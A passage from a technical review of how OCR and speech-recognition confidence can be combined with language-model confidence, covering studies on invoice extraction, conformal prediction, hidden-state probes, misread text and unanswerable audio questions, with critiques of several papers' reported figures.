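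Even a score taken from the right location may not be enough, because an answer can depend on words it doesn't repeat. In the contract with the struck-through terms, an OCR engine could correctly give "ninety (90)" a very high score even though the line through it cancelled the term. If the engine drops a "not", the missing word has no score to combine.

### An early test of the product rule

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *HYCEDIS*, compared the product rule with trained classifiers on a system that had no large language model. One part of the system recognised the characters in each line of a document, and another decided which field the line belonged to, such as "total" or "tax". The product rule multiplied the probabilities from the two parts. A simple trained classifier used all the probabilities from both parts, not just the highest ones. The full method, HYCEDIS, used the raw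 outputs of both parts, the recognised text and a measure of how unusual the page looked.

The table shows AUROC.

| Documents | Fields | Product | Simple classifier | HYCEDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese invoices, similar to the training data | 10,898 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Invoices from another Japanese company | 3,887 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian receipts, totals only | 103 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

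The simple classifier barely beat the product on familiar invoices and did worse on the other two collections, so HYCEDIS's lead probably comes largely from its additional information, not just from training. HYCEDIS also did poorly on the other company's invoices, where its ECE was 0.30. The paper's results on a fourth collection, SROIE, aren't reliable because three of the four baseline rows repeat figures that the paper gives elsewhere for versions of HYCEDIS.

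### How EXTRACTCONF combines its signals

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Nitesh Kumar of the software company Perfios applies the same idea to a large language model. Kumar's system, EXTRACTCONF, estimates whether GPT-4o has extracted each field of an invoice correctly. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a list of fields and fills in each one. The prompt pushes it to give an answer, so it tends to invent values for missing fields.
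2. In a second call, GPT-4o scans the whole invoice and lists the values that stand out. This call tends to miss inconspicuous fields instead.
3. Textract, Amazon's OCR engine, returns the words on the page with their positions and confidence scores.
4. A program calculates 40 features for each field. Fourteen describe token probabilities and entropy, twelve compare the answers with the OCR output or use its scores, and two measure whether the two calls agree. Seven more concern the part of the page each call used, including how sharp the image is there, and five give the type of field.
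5. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns the features into one score.

Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 fields from DocILE, a public collection of business invoices, and tested it on another 267. GPT-4o got about 73% of the fields right.

| Signals | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
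| Classifier with token features | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier with OCR features | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier with everything except the second call | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| Classifier with everything | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Classifier with everything, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

Training a classifier on token features produced the largest gain, raising AUROC from 0.705 for mean token probability to 0.880. Every classifier also took the field type as an input, which may explain part of that gain. Adding all the other signals raised AUROC by only another 0.048. A developer without OCR scores could therefore still gain a lot from the language model's own probabilities.

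Combining the signals didn't calibrate the score. Its ECE was 0.199, worse than the ECE from five samples. Kumar then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the share of correct answers among those with similar scores in a separate labelled set, and never gives a higher score a lower probability. This reduced ECE to 0.034 but left AUROC almost the same, because isotonic regression hardly changes the ranking.

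Kumar also tested the classifier on 828 fields from receipts without retraining it. AUROC was 0.858 and ECE was 0.237. Recalibrating with a different method lowered ECE to 0.025, but this required labelled receipts. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for a new kind of document. However, that seems to be the number of fields held out in each round of five-fold cross-validation, so each recalibration probably used the other 660 or so.

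### Problems with the EXTRACTCONF results

The test set is too small to separate the closer scores. With about 196 right and 71 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.02, so 0.896 for OCR features and 0.880 for token features aren't clearly different. The paper nevertheless concludes that document quality predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty. Chance could also explain part of the full combination's 0.032 lead over OCR features alone, but its lead over mean token probability is too large for chance to explain.

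The label "OCR features" is also misleading, because the two most important ones measure agreement between GPT-4o and Textract. The paper describes them as measures of OCR confidence, but its own list defines them as the share of OCR candidates near the answer that are at least 75% or 90% similar to it. Textract's own confidence scores are among the other features, but Kumar didn't test them separately, so the results don't show how much they add.

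One of the paper's headline results, 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, is impossible because only 73.3% of all fields were right. Out of 1,000 fields, the system would accept 800, of which at most 733 could be right, so accuracy couldn't exceed 91.6%. The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band", so the figure may belong to a smaller group of answers.

The reported AURC of 0.043 also looks wrong. With this many right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.928 implies an AURC of at least about 0.056. The paper's claim that the second call was the most valuable addition is based on the 0.043 figure, so that claim is doubtful too.

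It isn't clear whether GPT-4o received the invoice image or Textract's text. The paper refers to a model "transcribing OCR noise", which suggests text, but it also presents the work as a use of multimodal models and treats the OCR output as a separate check. If GPT-4o received the image, a match with Textract means that two systems read the same value independently. If it received only Textract's text, a match mainly shows that it copied a value instead of inventing one. An amount that Textract misread would still match, so the check would miss the hidden errors that matter most in a cascade.

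### Larger tests on page images

Kumar works for a software vendor, so results from other groups are useful. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, ran a similar test on DocILE. They used about 5,100 fields, roughly 19 times as many as Kumar used. Two vision-language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the page images and stated a confidence for each value.

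A classifier then checked each value in three ways. It judged legibility from the sharpness of the image and the value's match with the OCR text. It compared the value's position with where that field appeared on similar past documents. It also applied rules, such as that the net amount plus tax must equal the total. The last two columns below show the share of fields that could skip human review under each score, with an error rate of at most 10% among those fields.

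| Documents and model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, combined | Approved, stated | Approved, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.6% | 39% |
| Real invoices, Gemini | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.1% | 43% |
| Synthetic invoices, Qwen | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 66% |
| Synthetic invoices, Gemini | 0.60 | 1.00 | 7.0% | 71% |
| Advertising orders, Qwen | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.9% | 61% |
| Advertising orders, Gemini | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.1% | 67% |

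Jin and colleagues then used the score to choose between the two models' answers when the models disagreed. This raised the approved share to 49% on real invoices, 72% on synthetic ones and 71% on advertising orders. Each model got only 52% to 54% of values right on the real invoices, so even a perfect confidence score would have allowed only about 60% of one model's answers to be approved.

OCR confidence couldn't have produced all of this gain, because some of the mistakes weren't reading errors. In one example, Gemini gave the time of printing as the invoice's issue date with a stated confidence of 94%, while the combined score was 8%. In another, it confused the sender with the customer, and the scores were 95% and 15%. An OCR engine could read every word on those pages correctly, and its high confidence would be justified. The classifier didn't use the OCR engine's confidence scores,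 so this test doesn't show what they would have added.

*VERDICT* tests on 15,291 fields from documents similar to the training data, and on two sets of unfamiliar forms. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether Gemini's value was right, using the version of Qwen with further training. Gemini's own token probabilities weren't available, so the table uses Qwen's token probabilities from when it marked each value's location.

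| Signals | Familiar documents | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.793 | 0.531 | 0.699 |
| Token probabilities and OCR match | 0.906 | 0.614 | 0.769 |
| Token probabilities and internal activations | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.814 |
| All of these | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |

The OCR match did better than token probabilities in all three sets. Combining every signal worked best on familiar documents but not on either set of unfamiliar forms, where the patterns the classifier had learned in Qwen's activations no longer held.

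P M and colleagues also trained a classifier that used only OCR matching, with no model to mark locations. On familiar documents, with a confidence threshold of 0.90, it accepted 13% of the values, and 92.4% of those were right. The full combination accepted 45%, and 94.5% of those were right. On the shareholder notices, which print most values exactly as they should be extracted, OCR matching at a threshold of 0.50 accepted more values than the combination (87% against 74%), with higher accuracy (85% against 82%).

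Thresholds didn't carry over to new documents, just as English thresholds didn't carry over to other languages. At a threshold of 0.90, 94.5% of the values accepted by the full combination were right on familiar documents, but only 82% were right on shareholder notices. A second score estimates whether Qwen marked the right location. Labelling about 120 fields from the new forms raised that score's AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the filings. P M and colleagues don't report using the same method to improve confidence in the value itself.

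### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score into a decision with a guaranteed average error rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rombach and Mehdiyev, 2026) applies it to photographs of receipts. The model it uses, LayoutLMv2, takes the OCR text, its position and the image, and labels each piece of text as a date, a price, a total and so on, rather than writing answers.

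They set aside 100 labelled receipts, recorded the model's raw score for the correct label of each item, and found the score that 98% of the correct labels reached. For each item on a new receipt, the method keeps every label that reaches this score. An item with one remaining label can skip human review, while an item with two or more goes to a person.

On 472 test receipts, 70% of items had only one label left, and that label was right 98.3% of the time. But 41% of the receipts contained at least one item whose correct label was missing. The guarantee still holds, because it covers the average item and not the whole receipt. A receipt has about 40 words, so if each had an independent 1.7% chance of a miss, about half of the receipts would contain one. Some fields also did worse than the average. For amounts labelled as tips, the correct label was included only 93.1% of the time.

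When Rombach and Mehdiyev required a 99.5% guarantee instead of 98%, items kept 12 possible labels on average and none had just one, so a person would have had to check every item.

The guarantee covers only the label. If the OCR system misreads a total of 12.50 as 72.50, the label "total" is still correct, and the method counts the item as a success. The guarantee also assumes that new receipts resemble the ones set aside, so it can fail when a shop changes its layout or the scans get worse.

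Jin and colleagues used a related method that sets the threshold on a labelled sample so that, with high probability, the error rate among approved extracted values stays below the target. For an actual cascade, the sample would need to include typical OCR errors, with the correct values taken from the original pages.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) used token probabilities to set conformal thresholds for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The documents were drug labels and radiology reports in clean digital text, not OCR output. The models were underconfident on the drug labels and overconfident on the radiology reports, so the two document types needed very different thresholds.

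### Speech and translation

Combining signals is an older idea in speech research. In *ASR error management for improving spoken language understanding*, Simonnet, Ghannay and colleagues (2017) worked with French phone calls about tourist bookings. Their system picked out concepts such as a town or a date from transcripts with a word error rate of about 24%. It made errors on 20.9% of the concepts without confidence scores. Adding the recogniser's word probabilities lowered this to 20.5%, and adding a separately trained confidence score lowered it to 19.9%.

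That result concerns accuracy, but they also tested whether agreement indicates reliability. When four versions of the system gave the same output, 96% of the concepts they reported were right, and they found 72% of all the concepts in the calls. A weighted combination of the four found 85% of all the concepts, but only 91% of those it reported were right. However, all four versions read the same transcript, so they could agree on a town name that had been transcribed incorrectly.

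For speech translation, *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features* (2016) estimated the confidence of each translated word from both the recogniser and the translation system. It describes its research group's earlier work as the first attempt at this.

No published study seems to have combined speech recognition or translation scores with a large language model's answer confidence and measured AUROC or ECE. Spoken commands would suit such a test because the model mostly copies names and numbers from the transcript, so a program could easily find the recogniser's scores for those words.

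### Sending doubtful answers to a person

The usual response to a low score is human review. Under Lonkar's rule, the threshold for review depends on what an error costs. In the earlier example, where a review costs $5, the threshold was 93% for a $100 error. It falls to 73% for a $20 error, and review is never worthwhile for a $5 error.

Reviewers may accept a wrong value or change a right one, and Lonkar recommends counting these mistakes separately from the errors they catch. Reviewers should see the relevant part of the page, the value exactly as printed and the result of any arithmetic check. Lonkar's work is theoretical. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, underlining doubtful words hardly helped people correct transcripts.

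The review workload can remain large. In Jin and colleagues' test on real invoices, reviewers would still have to check 51% of fields at a 10% error target and 72% at a 5% target. Even the stricter target allows one wrong value in every 20 approved, which is a lot for payments. An invoice with ten fields, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, would be entirely correct only about 60% of the time.

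### Asking a question that fits the error

In a live conversation, the best question to ask the speaker depends on what went wrong. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng and colleagues used their error detectors to choose GPT-5.2's questions. If a word is both noisy and unfamiliar, GPT-5.2 asks about its meaning or spelling, since having the speaker repeat an unfamiliar name wouldn't help.

The detectors found many errors that the recogniser's own scores missed. On clear recordings of financial calls, they caught 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for a score based on entropy, when both wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct words. On accented English, the figures were 39% and 13%. But on one of four collections unlike the training data, the entropy score did better, catching 75% of the wrong words compared with 44% for the detectors.

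On noisy financial speech, three rounds of questions lowered the word error rate from 17.6% to 15.2%, then 13.9%, then 12.1%. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade a dialogue system's responses to two sets of distorted requests. With questions, the average grade rose from 75.3 to 82.7 on one set and from 69.1 to 82.5 on the other. With correct text, the grades were 86.7 and 84.5.

When speech was accented or noisy, asking the speaker clearly worked better than having GPT-5.2 correct the transcript once from a list of alternatives, as one would expect if the reply restores information that the transcript has lost. On clearly read newspaper text, the two methods did about equally well.

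Part of the benefit may come from asking a question at all, even if it is the wrong one. Another detector, which classifies the type of distortion, recognised missing audio well but identified noise and echo poorly. When it misidentified the cause, the conversation still improved about 60% as much as usual.

Making the simulated users less cooperative didn't significantly change the grades, but the voice used for the replies mattered. For speakers with Indian accents, questions lowered the word error rate from 6.1% to 4.7% with a standard synthetic voice, and to 5.2% with a voice that kept the speaker's accent.

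The questions depend only on the recogniser's errors, not on GPT-5.2's confidence in its answer, so the system may ask about a word that makes no difference to the request. A combined score could prevent this by checking whether the possible readings lead to different answers. If a caller's order could be heard as fifteen or fifty chairs, the system should ask how many before placing the order, but it doesn't need to ask before transferring the call to the furniture department.

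## Does reading the image or hearing the audio directly make confidence more reliable?

Direct input gives a model information that a transcript leaves out, and in some tests it makes answers more accurate, but there is less evidence that it makes confidence more reliable. Models that receive the image or the sound still misread odd strings as familiar words and answer questions when the recording doesn't contain enough information, often with high confidence. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations catch more of these mistakes, though they work best on material like their training data. No published study seems to have compared ECE or AUROC for a cascade and a direct model on the same questions.

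### Noticing the blur or filling the gap

In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript "60 mph", so it can't check whether the sign said 50. A vision-language model receives the image, so it could lower its confidence if dirt covers part of the first digit. An audio-language model could do the same when a passing lorry drowns out a word.

Models that read the image directly can also fill a gap with a likely word, as fluent OCR systems do. In a cascade, that guess appears in a transcript that someone can compare with the page, while a direct model may show only its answer.

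*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested whether confidence falls as image quality drops, using photos of food rather than text. Two models, each with about 2 billion parameters, chose the name of a dish from four options. Qwen2-VL-2B got 99% right on clear photos and 22% on very dark ones, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%, and its average token probability fell by 6 points. The other model, SmolVLM, also stayed confident on the very dark photos, while its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%.

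On less damaged photos, Qwen's token probability separated right answers from wrong ones well, usually with an AUROC above 0.9. But each condition had only 100 photos and few mistakes, so these figures are imprecise. On the darkest photos, the AUROC was 0.62. Ferdous recommends checking image quality with a separate program before the model runs, because a confidence threshold wouldn't catch this failure.

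### Finding misreadings in the hidden states

Yao and colleagues tested eight existing methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer questions about text in images and videos. Their four benchmarks covered documents, charts, street scenes and video from wearable cameras. Their main measure, abstention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the system answered when the model was right or declined when it was wrong. The table shows averages for some of the methods.

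| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.427 | 0.504 |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Model trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Probes on hidden states | 0.750 | 0.727 |

The paper's figures imply that declining every question would have scored about 0.55 for either model. Relying on stated confidence was therefore only slightly better than declining every question for Qwen, and worse for Gemma. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Qwen almost never did.

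The last row is the paper's own method, which uses the model's hidden states (its internal activations for each token at each layer). For each layer, Yao and colleagues averaged these activations over the answer's tokens and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the average whether the answer was right. They then picked the five layers whose probes did best on a separate set of questions and combined those probes' predictions by vote. The method outputs a decision to answer or decline, not a calibrated probability.

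The paper reports a gain of 7.6% over the best baseline, but the averages in the table show a gain of about 6% over both models, with 0.74 for the probes and 0.69 for the trained judge. For Qwen alone, the gain is 2.8 percentage points. On two of the four benchmarks, the methods also seem to have judged sets of answers that differed in accuracy, so small differences between rows are weak evidence that one method is better.

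On three benchmarks, the probes worked best in the middle layers, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma. Yao and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions changes its final layers most and damages the signs of uncertainty there. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that, in languages other than English, a language model's calibration was often best a few layers before the last one. On the fourth benchmark, OCRBench v2, which has the widest range of tasks, the probes did well at most layers.

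Probes' accuracy depends heavily on their training data. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen's probes on charts, maps and web pages, abstention accuracy on the other three benchmarks averaged 0.537, compared with 0.680 for agreement among samples. Probes trained on OCRBench v2 did better than agreement on the other benchmarks, scoring 0.668 against 0.631. A company using probes would therefore need a varied set of checked answers to train them on, as well as access to the model's hidden states.

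### Training a model to leave a gap

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models indicate when they can't read something. Its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test cases from identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with parts of the answers blurred or covered. A model should copy clear characters, copy and flag damaged but recognisable ones, and leave a space for the rest. If a stain completely covers "ti" in "Beautiful", the correct transcript has a gap there, even though the letters are easy to guess.

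GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. He and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. Training on worked examples brought its score to 52.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 58.1. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward depended on how closely an answer matched the correct clear characters, unclear characters and final text.

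All three parts of the reward mattered. When He and colleagues rewarded the model only for the clear characters, it scored 44.2 on unclear ones, down from 61.3 with the full reward. The training did little harm to ordinary reading. On three standard OCR tests, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original.

The benchmark probably makes untrained models look worse than they are. GPT-4o scored lower on the clear characters (22.8) than on the unclear ones (36.1), so it may have struggled with the required format as well as with damaged text. The paper also gives identical scores for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, which suggests a mistake in at least one row. Some of the training data came from the same receipt collection as some of the test data.

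Even so, the result shows that training can make a model leave gaps where it would otherwise guess. Gaps help a person or program check the transcript, but they don't indicate how likely the remaining characters are to be right.

### Reading odd strings as familiar words

Models can also misread clear text. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited a "MOTEL" sign to say "MMOTEL", and models still read "MOTEL". Their benchmark has 1,730 samples, many with isolated numbers, incomplete words or rare strings. GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100, while people scored 96.8.

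Liu and colleagues found that layers with more attention on the part of the image containing the text were less likely to favour the wrong word. They mixed a small amount of the most attentive layer's hidden state into the final layer, which raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 without retraining.

Some newer models have largely overcome the problem. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the English words in ordinary text and printed the pages. They ran 15 systems on these pages and counted how often an error on a scrambled word was to restore the original word. The table shows five of them.

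| System | Rise in WER from scrambling | Errors that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (classical OCR) | 0.2 points | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 points | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.3 points | 27% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised OCR model) | 3.4 points | 59% |

Gemini 3 Flash copied scrambled English about as faithfully as Tesseract, so a general vision-language model can transcribe text without rewriting it. The small Qwen models also made more mistakes on the undamaged words around the scrambled ones; for Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on those words was about seven times as high as on a clean page. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that, on altered Ancient Greek and Arabic, all five vision-language models they tested strayed further from the printed text than either of two traditional systems.

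Rewriting is harmful when the odd string is a serial number or an unusual surname, and low average error rates can hide such mistakes. On the Uruguayan archive pages, Gardella and colleagues measured a median CER of 1.7% for Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, the lowest of any system. But its mean CER was 11.2%, slightly worse than the 10.2% of DocTR, a classical system, because it transcribed a few pages very badly. Some models got stuck repeating the same characters, often after a long row of dots, an error a reader would notice at once.

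The models' invented names are much harder to spot. In lists of people, vision-language models added names that weren't on the page, even where the print was clear. Historians use such archives to identify victims of state violence, so one extra name could do real harm while barely changing the character error rate. Spelling corrections were inconsistent. Qwen fixed the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", so a reader couldn't rely on the model either to preserve the original spelling or to correct it.

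These studies of misreading didn't measure confidence, so they don't show whether token entropy, which Kaltchenko tested on GPT-4o, would flag such errors.

### Uncertainty methods for audio-language models

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five measures of uncertainty on Audio Flamingo 3 and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, using questions about speech, music and other sounds. One measure, semantic entropy, groups ten sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups, so answers that differ only in wording don't count as disagreement.

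Across the four general benchmarks, AUROC averaged 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.74 for the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. Two measures based on the probability of the answer's full wording averaged only 0.62 and 0.64.

The ranking of methods was less stable on tests of invented sounds and unanswerable questions. On AQUA-Bench, which includes questions with no valid answer, self-judgement had an AUROC of 0.79 for the larger Qwen model but 0.52 for the smaller one. A developer who picks a method based on ordinary questions may therefore find that it fails on invented sounds or unanswerable questions.

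Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, got better results from token probability. They told four models to begin each answer with the letter of the chosen option and used the probability of that first token as the confidence score. AUROC averaged 0.740, compared with 0.708 for disagreement among ten samples, which takes far more computation. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a single letter has no alternative wordings that would split its probability.

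When Grace and Wang removed the answer options from four of their five benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%, but the best confidence measures still had an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.70. Confidence in the first token predicted correctness less well without the options, since an open answer can go wrong at a later word.

They also tested whether the uncertainty scores depended on the audio at all. They removed either the audio or the question, but always kept the answer options.

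| Input | Accuracy | AUROC of first-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, question and options | 57.7% | 0.74 |
| Audio and options | 54.2% | 0.73 |
| Question and options | 39.9% | 0.63 |

Removing the question may have made little difference because the options often reveal what it is about. Removing the audio raised disagreement among samples by about a quarter, so the models reacted to the missing evidence, but their uncertainty became less reliable at identifying wrong answers. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since more of the right answers were lucky guesses. Neither study tried masking one name in the recording, which is a much smaller change than removing all of it.

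Grace and Wang also showed the models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers. This lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The scores seem more useful to a separate program that decides whether to accept an answer.

### Questions that the recording can't answer

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compared direct audio with a cascade on 376 questions about recordings of people reading short passages aloud. The recordings did not contain the answers to 235 of the questions. The direct model was Qwen2-Audio, and the cascade combined Whisper-medium with Qwen2.5-7B. Both were allowed to say that they didn't know.

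Qwen2-Audio nevertheless answered 69.8% of the unanswerable questions, and the cascade answered 67.7%. The cascade also refused 11.3% of the questions that did have answers, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio. Hearing the recording therefore didn't make the model clearly better at recognising unanswerable questions, though it avoided most needless refusals.

A synthetic voice would have given a very different result. Nesterenko and colleagues asked 126 of the unanswerable questions about both synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. The cascade answered 11.1% of them with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human readers. Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6% and 72.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors in the transcripts apparently made the text model much more likely to answer when it should have refused, which is indirect evidence that it doesn't become suitably cautious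 when its transcript gets worse.

Sampling didn't reveal the mistakes. On 92% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen2-Audio either answered all ten times or refused all ten times, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.77 before the model began answering. The useful signal came from the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the question, not from the part that represented the sound. The 0.77 is imprecise, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.86, because the smaller of the two groups the probe had to separate contained only 25 questions.

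### Does direct input make answers more accurate?

Results on accuracy are mixed. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, direct audio did better than the matched cascade at every noise level. In Nesterenko's paired test, switching from synthetic to human speech lowered the cascade's accuracy on answerable questions by 22.7 points and the direct model's by 9.1.

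*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found the opposite when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. The stronger cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points, while direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the tasks. Whisper's training on a wide range of recordings may have made it better at handling noise than the audio parts of those models.

The paper also suggests that direct input may add little because Ultravox, an audio-language model, seems to form something like a transcript internally. On a news classification test, when both Ultravox and a cascade with the same language model were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In most of these shared errors, the transcript was correct. In another test, both systems misrecognized "mountie" as "Amante" and so missed the clue that the question was about Canada.

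The two approaches can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from spoken commands in noise. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade selected the wrong action. The audio model could often recover the intended command in such cases, but in another example it replaced "rap" with "rock". Both are types of music, so the resulting command would still look plausible.

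### Keeping a second reading

Without a separate upstream system, there are no word scores to check and no independent transcript to compare with the answer. The model can write its own transcript, but that transcript could contain the same guess that affected the answer.

A developer can avoid this loss by running a conventional OCR engine alongside the vision-language model. The invoice tests by Jin and colleagues and by P M and colleagues did this, and agreement with the OCR text helped to identify the right answers. A conventional engine should be a useful check because it tends to make different errors, whereas a second vision-language model might repeat the first one's mistake. Tesseract wouldn't change "MMOTEL" to the familiar word "MOTEL", so the two readings would differ and the system could flag the text for a person to check.

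The check would also raise many false alarms on poor scans. Tesseract made many errors on the Uruguayan pages, so its reading would often differ from a correct one.
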